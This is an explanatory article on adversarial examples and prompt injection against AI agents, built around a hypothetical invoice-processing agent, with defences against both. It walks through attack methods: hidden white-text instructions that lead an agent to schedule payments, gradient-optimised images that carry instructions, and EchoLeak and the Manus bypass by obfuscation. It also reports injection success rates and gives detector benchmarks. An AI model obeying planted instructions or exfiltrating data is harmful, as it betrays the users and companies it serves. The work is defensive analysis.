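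Malware is harder to alter than a photograph because the altered program must still run and do its damage. A detector may reduce a program to a list of features, such as the functions it calls. An attacker can calculate a list that the detector would accept, but then needs a working program that produces it. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a problem of getting from feature space back to problem space, and cite Pierazzi and colleagues, who solved it for Android malware. Since nobody inspects a program by eye, the attacker can make larger changes than in a photograph, such as adding a large amount of harmless code, if the program still works.

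### Objects in front of a camera

A perturbation on a physical object reaches the model through a camera, at a distance and angle that the attacker doesn't control. Changes of one or two levels per pixel are unlikely to survive printing, shadow and blur. Attackers therefore make larger changes to a smaller area and optimise them for many views at once. At each step, their software applies random rotations, sizes and lighting to the altered object and follows the average gradient. Researchers call this expectation over transformation:

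find δ that maximises the average of J(t(x + δ), y) over random transformations t

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues attacked a road-sign classifier with perturbations designed to work under varying conditions. They put black and white stickers on real signs, and the classifier misread the signs, as Vassilev and colleagues recount. A driver would have seen the stickers but could easily have mistaken them for vandalism. In another early experiment, Sharif and colleagues printed a pattern on spectacle frames that let the wearer evade a face-recognition system or pass for someone else.

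An attack that misleads a sign classifier may not cause the car to make a wrong decision. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but overall success rates were much lower than academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they have detected.

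If a car's vision system stores the signs it reads, an attack's success rate per frame can't stand in for its success rate per journey. Suppose stickers hide a sign in 90% of camera frames, and the car takes 20 frames as it approaches. If the frames were independent and one correct reading were enough for the system to store the sign, the attack would succeed only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Consecutive frames are not independent, so the real figure would be higher. Memory might help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because a single false reading could then be enough.

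### Why do models have these weaknesses?

Goodfellow and colleagues used several experiments to argue against early explanations that attributed these errors to the extreme non-linearity of neural networks or to overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data. Under those explanations, each model would have its own scattered blind spots. When the researchers gradually increased ε along the gradient direction, the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. They also combined twelve networks, which should have averaged out individual quirks, but the combination still got 91.1% of adversarial digits wrong. The strongly non-linear model made many mistakes, but its average confidence when wrong was only 1.2%.

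Near-linearity explains how many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's output. It explains less well why changing the input in a particular direction leads a model to classify it as "cat", and Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that it didn't account for every error.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these directions contain real information. They define a feature as any function g that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y · g(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. Training rewards a model for using any useful feature, robust or not. In photographs, non-robust features may be faint patterns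 that people never notice.

In the invoice example, the number of days since a supplier changed its bank details is a useful feature, but a fraudster can increase it just by waiting. The model isn't malfunctioning when it uses this number, and an auditor would use it too.

To test their explanation, Ilyas and colleagues took ordinary training images and chose a wrong class at random for each. They perturbed each image until a standard model assigned it to that class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog. A new model trained on these apparently mislabelled images performed well on normal, correctly labelled ones. Only the perturbations connected the training images to their labels, so they must have contained patterns that help to identify real cats, rather than merely exploiting flaws in the first model.

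In another experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. Ordinary training on the cleaned images produced a model with some resistance to attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found only weak resistance. With changes of up to 8 of 255 levels, the model classified 2.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for a model trained directly on adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the cleaned images still contain non-robust features.

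There is also good evidence that flaws in individual models exist alongside these features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that don't use useful features. Crawford and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial images with ones built not to transfer to similar models. They randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured both sets. Afterwards, 95.1% of the ordinary images kept the attacker's chosen label, compared with only 3.9% of the non-transferable ones. Most of the non-transferable images (85.7%) went back to the correct label.

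Crawford and colleagues found that a sizeable share of successful attacks used flaws specific to one model when only very small perturbations were allowed, while most used features shared by other copies of the model when larger ones were allowed. Their method assumes that models trained from different random starting points learn similar things, which they admit will not hold for every design or dataset.

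Near-linearity and non-robust features are better seen as complementary explanations. Near-linearity explains how small changes add up to a large change in the model's output, while non-robust features explain how those changes alter the patterns the model uses to classify the input. Both explanations predict that attacks built against one model will also work on others, as they do against commercial models. Flaws peculiar to one model don't explain this.

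Researchers still disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of a dataset. If so, a developer can't simply delete them, because some of the patterns that an attacker exploits also help the model get ordinary inputs right. This would be one reason for the inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Vassilev and colleagues describe.

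## How does text or an image in the input become a command?

The invoice agent, unlike the fraud model, takes its task from the text it processes, and several people with different levels of authority write parts of that text. When a clerk asks the agent to process the morning's invoices, software joins everything these people wrote into one sequence of tokens.

| Text in the sequence | Who wrote it | Should it set the agent's task? |
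|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | Yes |
| Request | The clerk | Yes, within the limits of the system prompt |
| Invoice | The supplier, or someone posing as one | No |
| Results of tool calls | Other software, often repeating outsiders' words | No |
| The agent's earlier output | The model | Only if it follows from the request |

The software marks where each part begins, usually with special tokens that the model has learned to associate with a developer, a user or a tool. But these markers are just more tokens in the sequence. At every step the model computes

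P(next token | system prompt, request, invoice, output so far)

and any earlier token can affect the result. The company wants the total on the invoice to affect the amount in a payment order. It doesn't want a sentence on the invoice to affect whether the agent skips its checks. Nothing in the calculation separates these two kinds of influence, so the model has to learn the difference from examples.

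OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes one way developers train models to resist injected instructions. An automated attacker called GPT-Red writes injections, and OpenAI trains the model to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. This makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but its resistance is still a learned tendency, so whether it refuses can depend on the instruction's wording and on anything else in the sequence. In a conventional payment system, by contrast, a clerk whose account has no permission to approve transfers can't approve one, however they word the request.

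Direct injection exploits the same weakness. Suppose the company also runs a chatbot for suppliers, with a system prompt that forbids it to discuss other suppliers' prices. A supplier who talks the chatbot into revealing those prices has overridden the developer's instructions with their own. OpenAI calls this a violation of the instruction hierarchy, in which a developer's instructions outrank a user's. OpenAI tests separately for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

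### Why SQL injection has a cure

SQL injection also begins when a program joins trusted and untrusted text. Suppose a web page lets staff look up a supplier by name, and a careless programmer builds the database command by pasting whatever the user types between two quotation marks. If the typed text contains a quotation mark, the name ends there, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. An attacker can use this to read or change the whole database.

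A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately as a value. The database works out the structure of the command before filling the placeholder. If someone types a database command instead of a name, the database looks for a supplier with that text as its name and finds none. No wording can get round this, because the database never interprets the value as a command.

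In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning against taking the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection too far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, accepts that in both attacks someone supplies data that a system treats as an instruction. But a database handles instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can label the data, train the model to give instructions priority, or try to detect injections, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

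Another difference would remain even if a model always knew which tokens came from a supplier. The author of a database query decides on the whole command before the data arrives, whereas the clerk who types "process these invoices" leaves the agent to work out what to do from what it reads. The agent might look up a purchase order if the invoice cites one, or question the total if the sums are wrong. The company therefore has to let invoices influence the agent in some ways but not others, and to tell these apart the agent has to understand what the text means and what a supplier is entitled to ask. Designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads the document avoid part of this problem, but they also restrict what the agent can do.

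David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", an older term for a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He writes that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

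The comparison with SQL still helps explain the cause, and David C himself draws on its history. SQL injection dates from the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. He fears that companies are now building language models into their products in the same way. The models' developers seem to agree that a cure is not likely soon. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection isn't a problem one can solve and move on from. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an article in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, despite the article's more optimistic title.

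### From an invoice to a payment

Suppose the planted paragraph in the fraudster's invoice is white text on a white background. When the clerk asks the agent to process the morning's invoices, a program extracts the text from the file. Such programs commonly extract all the text, whatever its colour, so the agent receives a paragraph that the clerk wouldn't see. David C gives a similar example, in which a job applicant hides text in a CV that tells the recruiter's language model to approve them for interview.

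The software then adds the extracted text to the sequence, after the system prompt and the clerk's request. Until now, the most probable next step was to look up the purchase order. The planted paragraph only has to make a different continuation more probable, even though the developer's instructions are still in the sequence. For example, it might state that the finance director has already approved this invoice and that the agent should schedule the transfer at once.

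If the attack works, the model may write a new plan that omits the comparison with the purchase order. The software adds this plan to the sequence too, so several later steps can depend on the model's own error as well as the attacker's paragraph. For example, an agent that has recorded an invoice as "approved" may be less likely to check it again.

Next the model produces a tool call to pay the attacker's account. The call runs with the agent's own permissions, so the payment system accepts it and returns a confirmation. The agent may then report the payment to the clerk as another processed invoice.

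The harm depends on which tools the agent has. If it could only summarise invoices, the same paragraph could produce a false summary but no payment. David C advises designers to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. According to a Menlo report cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers have already given agents access to their email, and 20% to their financial accounts.

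### Instructions in an image

Some invoices arrive as photographs or scans. A multimodal model encodes the picture and places it in the same sequence as the text. A model that can read a printed total in a photograph can also read a printed instruction, so the simplest way to inject an instruction through an image is to use a picture of words. The words can be small or faint, as long as the encoder picks them up. An operator who checks only the text of an email and its attachments will miss an instruction in the image.

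Agents that operate a computer through its screen are especially exposed because they commonly work from screenshots. Any web page, advertisement or chat message on the screen then reaches the model as part of an image, even if its author only typed text.

An attacker can also perturb an image so that it acts as an instruction without showing any words. Suppose they have the model's weights and want a particular output y*, such as the beginning of a payment order. They start from a harmless photograph x and search for a small change:

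find δ that maximises log P(y* | system prompt, request, x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The attacker can run the same gradient search as against an image classifier, but aim for a chosen output text instead of a wrong label. They don't know exactly what the clerk will type, so they can average the gradient over many likely requests, much as people attacking road sign classifiers average over angles and lighting. Images suit this kind of search better than text because a pixel can change by as little as one level out of 255, while the attacker can only change a token by replacing it with another one.

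An attacker without the model's weights could try a transfer attack like the one by Jia and colleagues, which made commercial models describe a different image from the one they received. If that other image showed a written instruction, the same method might deliver the instruction. But their success rates don't carry over to this attack, because a description can count as correct if it gets the general subject right, while a payment instruction with one wrong digit in the account number probably fails.

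These attacks use a perturbation to inject an instruction. Under OWASP's criterion they count as injection, because the attacker is manipulating the model's task rather than misleading it about the photograph. For the operator, the main difference from a picture of words is that the image may contain no readable text, so a person sees the original photograph and a program that extracts text finds none.

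Published image tests don't necessarily measure this risk. In the image tests for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI combined pictures with disallowed requests and measured whether the model responded safely. A model could do well on those tests and still follow an instruction in a supplier's photograph.

### Demonstrations on real products

The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's own emails and documents. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs discovered it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished patching it that May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

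Copilot was vulnerable because it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. An email from a stranger could therefore end up in the same input as confidential files. With one crafted email, an attacker could make Copilot send out data from that input. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack combined several bypasses, including one that evaded Microsoft's injection classifier and another that got around its removal of links.

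Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had seen EchoLeak's pattern in a dozen other products. The attacker's text makes the model put private data into a web address on the attacker's server, and the data leaves when someone clicks the link. EchoLeak was worse because it was "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to do anything. Willison traces the danger to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The invoice agent has all three if it can read the supplier file, open strangers' invoices and send email.

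Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It affected a real product but apparently had no victims. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft says attackers did not access sensitive user data.

A 2026 flaw in Manus, an AI agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts, had a different cause. Salt Labs, a security research team, first sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus warned the user about it. But the researchers concluded from its response that Manus had been trying to follow the instruction when a security mechanism stopped it. They then tried disguising the content, and eventually sent harmless code written in an obscure notation. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to inspect it, and in doing so ran the code on the server before warning the user.

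An outsider's email had thus become a running program inside the agent's working environment. TechRadar reports that Salt Labs disclosed the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and that nobody can exploit it any longer. Manus recognised the hidden instruction in its first response, which contradicts the article's claim that AI can't distinguish instructions from data and would carry out both. It failed when the instruction looked different and the inspection itself carried out the harmful step.

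The Hacker News (2026) describes a similar demonstration against Muse, Meta's personal agent. The security firm NebuSec showed that a malicious web page could extract a user's private conversations and stored memories without triggering a request for approval. An attacker could have extended the method to the credentials Muse stores for other accounts. NebuSec attacked no real users and says the Muse team has fixed every weakness it described.

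### Attempts on live websites

In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by Forcepoint in April 2026, Sewani describes ten injections from live websites. A payload is the part of an attack that does the damage. One contained a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and full instructions for completing the payment. Others were meant to make coding agents delete files or reveal a secret key that gives access to an online service.

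Several were milder. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* mentions one that told AI systems to credit a named person with the page's content and recommend him for consulting work. Another falsely claimed that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. On another site, Google found one that tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste their resources.

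People who create such pages hide the text from human readers by shrinking it to a single pixel, making it almost transparent, or placing it in comments and metadata that browsers don't display. Help Net Security reports that Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. One widely distributed payload looked like a test of which AI systems would respond. But neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

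Sewani considers the PayPal payload ready for use in an attack because its instructions are so exact. That detail is good evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that the payload ever worked. Neither Google nor the press reports on Forcepoint's findings name anyone who lost money or data. Counting suspicious text wouldn't show whether such attacks work either, because Google's early searches returned mostly research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, which contain the same phrases as the attacks.

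Researchers have successfully attacked real products and reported the attacks, and hostile attempts have appeared on the open web with no known result. None of these cases combines a malicious attacker with a confirmed victim. This is only partly reassuring, because victims may not recognise an injection. The invoice company would find a payment order from its own agent in the records, and might well attribute it to a mistake by the agent.

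### How often do injections succeed?

Developers publish injection rates in system cards, their reports on tests of a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used attacks from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large contest of this kind. They come from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes, so the testers and the developers aren't wholly separate.

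Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from contests in the first half of 2026. The attacks targeted agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer, and their goals included stealing data, destroying it and making unauthorised payments. In July 2026, Anthropic published its own results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. Schneier (2026) quotes the main figures in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

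| Model | In Anthropic's system card | In OpenAI's system card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | | 8.5% |

The two columns can't be combined into a single ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both, and its rates differ by seven percentage points, so the tests can't have been identical. Astra's rate is for a version with OpenAI's safeguards switched on, whereas Schneier quotes figures without giving a safeguard setting. Astra would score about 6% on Anthropic's test if its rate fell in the same proportion as Sol's, which isn't guaranteed.

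Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. If every attempt had the same independent 0.2% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that successes cluster, with attacks succeeding repeatedly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as an agent that operates a screen. Without safeguards, 17.8% of single attacks succeeded. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. But VentureBeat reports that the success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have included only a handful of scenarios. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards. An operator therefore can't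 take a rate for one kind of agent and apply it to another.

Safeguards can make a much larger difference than they did in the screen test. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, with the model reasoning before it acted, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. For the newer Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The scenarios aren't a random sample of what a determined attacker would try, so the result is encouraging but doesn't show that the problem is solved.

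OpenAI also tests its models against GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in these tests, about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks plausibly succeed more often because the model has to use a document's contents to do its job, so it can't simply ignore the text that carries the attack. For Astra, the rates fell to 0.01% and 0.21%.

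The second figure probably makes Astra look more secure than it is, because OpenAI trained the model with the same automated approach that it used for the test. Gray Swan's results imply a higher rate. Even with Astra's safeguards on, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, which requires an average success rate of at least 0.6% per attempt. The two kinds of test can also rank models differently. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, resisted GPT-Red's indirect attacks slightly better than Sol did, but were less robust than Sol in Anthropic's results.

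OpenAI ran another test that amounts to an indirect injection, although the company classes it as a test of communication between agents. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra found the board almost every time and interacted with it in 27% of runs, but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's rate does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

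Such rates are also hard to translate into losses, because attackers choose how often to try. If Opus 5's 2.0% applied to invoice agents, someone who sent 15 injected invoices to each of 100 companies could expect to hijack two of them, at almost no cost. The real figure could be lower, because most attackers are less skilled than the winners of a hacking contest. It could also be higher, because the attacks in Astra's test were static: Gray Swan took them from contests held months before the model's release. An attacker with access to the released model can keep rewriting an injection until it works, and only then send it to a victim.

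## What does input validation check, and against what baseline?

Training doesn't make a model resist every attack, so operators also check inputs before anyone acts on the output. The invoice company could use five kinds of check, from rules that a programmer can write in an afternoon to a second AI model. Each depends on its own assumption about how attacks differ from legitimate inputs.

### Format, type and range

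The simplest validator applies fixed rules. For the fraud model, it might require that the amount is positive, the number of recent invoices is a whole number, and the date of the last change of bank details isn't in the future. It can also compare fields, for example by checking that the items on an invoice add up to the total. For agents, OWASP recommends checking structured tool results against a declared schema, which lists the fields a result may contain and the type of each.

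These rules catch damaged files and careless attacks, including most of the altered card payments in Zeng and colleagues' attack on XGBoost. But an attacker who knows the rules can make an input that satisfies them all, as the £9,100 invoice does.

Rules work best for fields with few legitimate values. If an account-number field accepts only eight digits, nobody can put an instruction in it, although someone could still enter the wrong account number. The company can't write such tight rules for an invoice's free text, because it can't list everything an honest supplier might write.

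### Normalising text and exposing what is hidden

Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number, includes many characters that look alike or don't show at all. An attacker can use them to write an instruction that a language model may understand but a word filter misses. Normalisation converts text to a standard form before the other checks run.

OWASP lists several validation steps, each of which handles a problem the others don't. Unicode normalisation replaces variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones. The validator also has to remove zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, and text in the same colour as its background.

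Even converting capitals to lower case can go wrong. On a computer set to Turkish, a capital I becomes a dotless ı, so a filter for "ignore" doesn't match "IGNORE". OWASP recommends case-folding, which doesn't depend on the computer's language. A Cyrillic а in place of a Latin a remains after all these steps, because Unicode treats the two as different letters. The validator can map such look-alikes to one character and flag words that mix alphabets as suspicious.

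These steps would remove the white paragraph from the fraudster's invoice, but not the same paragraph in black type. They also rely on the model receiving the same text as the validator, which isn't the case if the model also receives a picture of the page.

### Similarity to a baseline

A validator can also compare each input with a baseline, the "ground truth data set" in OWASP's account, which is typically the model's training data. The method has five steps:

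1. Collect reference inputs that the operator believes are legitimate, such as last year's paid invoices, and set some of them aside.
2. Represent each input as a vector, which is a list of numbers.
3. Choose a distance that measures how far an input lies from the reference inputs.
4. Calculate this distance for the inputs set aside, and set a threshold. For a false-positive rate of 1%, choose the value that 1% of them exceed.
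5. Calculate the distance for each new input. Accept the input if it is below the threshold, and otherwise flag or reject it. An operator with two thresholds can flag the inputs between them and reject those above both.

The fourth step needs separate inputs because the reference inputs helped define what is normal, so they tend to lie closer to it than new ones do. It also needs many of them, because with only 200 invoices set aside, a 1% threshold depends on the two most unusual.

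For tabular data, OWASP's suggestions include the Mahalanobis distance. If x is the input's vector, μ the average of the reference vectors and Σ their covariance matrix (which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together), the distance is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose the average invoice is for £5,000, with a standard deviation of £2,000, and suppliers send an average of four invoices a month, with a standard deviation of two. Suppliers that bill more often tend to send smaller invoices, and the correlation between the two features is −0.8. An £8,000 invoice is 1.5 standard deviations from the average on both features whether the supplier sent one invoice last month or seven. But the invoice from the supplier that sent one fits the usual pattern of large, infrequent bills, so its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.6, compared with 4.7 for the other. A validator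 with a threshold of 3 would flag only the invoice from the supplier that sent seven, whereas one that checked each feature separately would treat both invoices alike.

The same distance can work for images if the validator applies it to a neural network's internal features instead of the pixels. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Lee and colleagues averaged the features of each image class and measured a new image's distance from the nearest average. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still uses this detector for comparison and describes the assumption behind it, that perturbations typically push inputs away from natural data. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses the distance to look for jailbreak prompts.

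That assumption fails for the invoice fraudster, who can bring the invoice closer to the average by cutting it from £9,800 to £9,100, or by waiting another week if most suppliers changed their bank details long ago.

For text, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. If a and b are two such vectors, a common embedding distance is

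distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The validator can measure this distance from a new text's vector to its nearest neighbours in the reference set.

Long documents make this harder. Suppose an invoice has 19 ordinary passages with identical embeddings and one planted passage whose embedding is at right angles to theirs. If the document's embedding were the average of all 20, the planted passage would move it by a cosine distance of about 0.001. Real embedding models are more complicated, but the example shows how ordinary text can hide a planted passage. Checking each passage separately avoids this problem, but gives every legitimate invoice 20 chances to trigger a false alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1% per passage, the validator would flag about 18% of legitimate invoices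 if the errors were independent.

The method's main advantage is that it needs no examples of attacks, so it can catch a new kind of attack if the inputs look unusual. It assumes that attacks are unusual and honest inputs aren't, but OWASP warns that "not all anomalous input is malicious, and not all malicious input is anomalous". It gives the example of a self-driving car that was trained only on vehicles, pedestrians and common animals such as dogs and cats, and then meets a horse, which is unusual input but not an attack. Detecting unusual inputs also depends on how well the reference inputs represent what the system receives.

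### Comparing outputs on the original and a simplified input

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed a validator that runs the model on both an image and a simplified copy, then compares the outputs. Reducing the number of colours should not stop the model from recognising a cat in an ordinary photograph, but it may disrupt a perturbation made of tiny, precise changes.

One way to simplify an image is to reduce its colour depth. Xu and colleagues used the most extreme version for handwritten digits, making every pixel black or white. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 achieves nothing, because both values become 0. Another way is median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood. This removes attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount, which would survive a reduction in colour depth.

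If g(x) is the model's list of probabilities for each class, and x′ is the simplified image, the score adds up the differences:

score = Σᵢ |g(x)ᵢ − g(x′)ᵢ|

The score runs from 0 to 2. Suppose a model gives an image a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, but gives the simplified copy 20% and 80%. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, above the threshold of about 1.21 that Xu and colleagues used for ImageNet photographs. They ran several simplifications and took the highest score, because an operator doesn't know which attack to expect.

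They set each threshold using only honest images, so that no more than 5% of them would exceed it. On a separate set of images, they found:

| Image collection | Successful attacks detected | Honest images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The last false-positive rate is well above the 5% target, even though both halves of the data came from the same collection. The detection rates are averages, and detection varies widely by attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every example from some newer attacks but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest. Xu and colleagues suspect that these examples evaded detection because the method makes larger changes to the images. The attacks were also static, so the results don't measure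 how well the detector works against an attacker who knows about it.

Feature squeezing relies on simplification destroying the perturbation but leaving the legitimate content. It would probably miss the forged CT scans that Mirsky and colleagues made, because a convincing fake tumour would still look like a tumour in a coarser image. An operator who doesn't want to reject inputs can use a variant that OWASP describes, in which the software uses the output from the distorted copy if the two outputs differ strongly and keeps the original output otherwise.

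### Classifiers that recognise attacks

Developers can also train a second model to tell attacks from normal inputs. OWASP describes detector networks for perturbations that examine either the input or the main model's internal features as it processes that input. Unlike the baseline method, this requires examples of attacks, and the detector may not recognise attacks that differ from those examples.

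To build an injection classifier, developers collect texts and label each one as harmless or as an injection. They then train a pretrained language model further on these examples to output the probability that a text contains an injection. Finally, they choose the probability threshold for flagging a text. *PromptShield* (2025) recommends measuring detection and false-positive rates at many thresholds and choosing one with a low false-positive rate, because most inputs in practice are harmless.

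Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, found that widely used open-source detectors rely on some mix of such a classifier, handwritten patterns for known attack phrases, and a search for similar texts in a store of past attacks. The search reverses the baseline method by flagging inputs that are close to known attacks instead of far from normal ones. It can't catch an attack whose meaning is new, and the patterns miss paraphrases. In tests on attacks from three academic benchmarks, the patterns in Munirathinam's own tool caught about 92% of the attacks that explicitly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections without such wording.

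Classifiers cope better with paraphrases, but their results depend heavily on the data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on the text that agents receive from tools. To get harmless examples, Liu ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, without an attacker or a language model. The table shows four of the detectors. The first two columns use each detector's default threshold, and the last two use a threshold set for each test to give 1% false positives. BIPIA is a separate benchmark of injections in emails, tables and answers about code.

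| Detector | Harmless tool results flagged | Harmless tasks blocked | AgentDojo injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |

False alarms affect a larger share of tasks than of results because a task has three or four results on average, and one false alarm can stop the whole task. The false alarms often have no obvious cause. For example, PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

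According to Liu, detectors work on inputs that have the same form as their training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another benchmark, but as short prompts. When Liu placed these instructions inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had trained on and 55.8% of the others, so training on the wording didn't help. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on agent tasks, had training data in the right form (injections planted in documents and tool results), but the data contained none of the test attacks that Liu searched for.

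Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar weakness. On test data like its training data, one detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Yet it blocked about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts that they took from public collections. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often the detector blocks harmless prompts in ordinary use.

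An operator can use a general-purpose language model as the judge, without special training. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prompted a model to decide whether a tool result contained an injection and, if so, to quote it. Software then deleted the quoted words and passed the rest to the agent. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the method wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean results from AgentDojo and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. With the older GPT-3.5, the rates were 11.2% and 15.7%.

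These results are much better than those of most small classifiers, although Shi and colleagues measured them on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Such a judge costs more and takes longer to run. It is also a language model that reads the attacker's text, and OWASP warns that crafted inputs may influence it. The method also assumes that the judge can tell what the user wanted, which is difficult when someone asks an agent to "follow the instructions in this email."

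A low score from any detector can itself do harm. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines cases in which a detector gives a real attack a low probability and the system using it treats that score as strong evidence of safety. The invoice company would make this mistake if it let the agent skip other checks whenever the detector's score was low.

### Three meanings of ground truth

"Ground truth" can mean three different things, and they support different conclusions about an input.

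| Ground truth | Example at the invoice company | What it can show about a new invoice |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of past inputs | Last year's paid invoices | Whether it is unusual |
| Labels that people assigned | An auditor's list of genuine and fraudulent invoices | Whether it resembles the ones the auditor considered fraudulent |
| An independent measurement of the same fact | The warehouse's record of what arrived | Whether what it claims is true |

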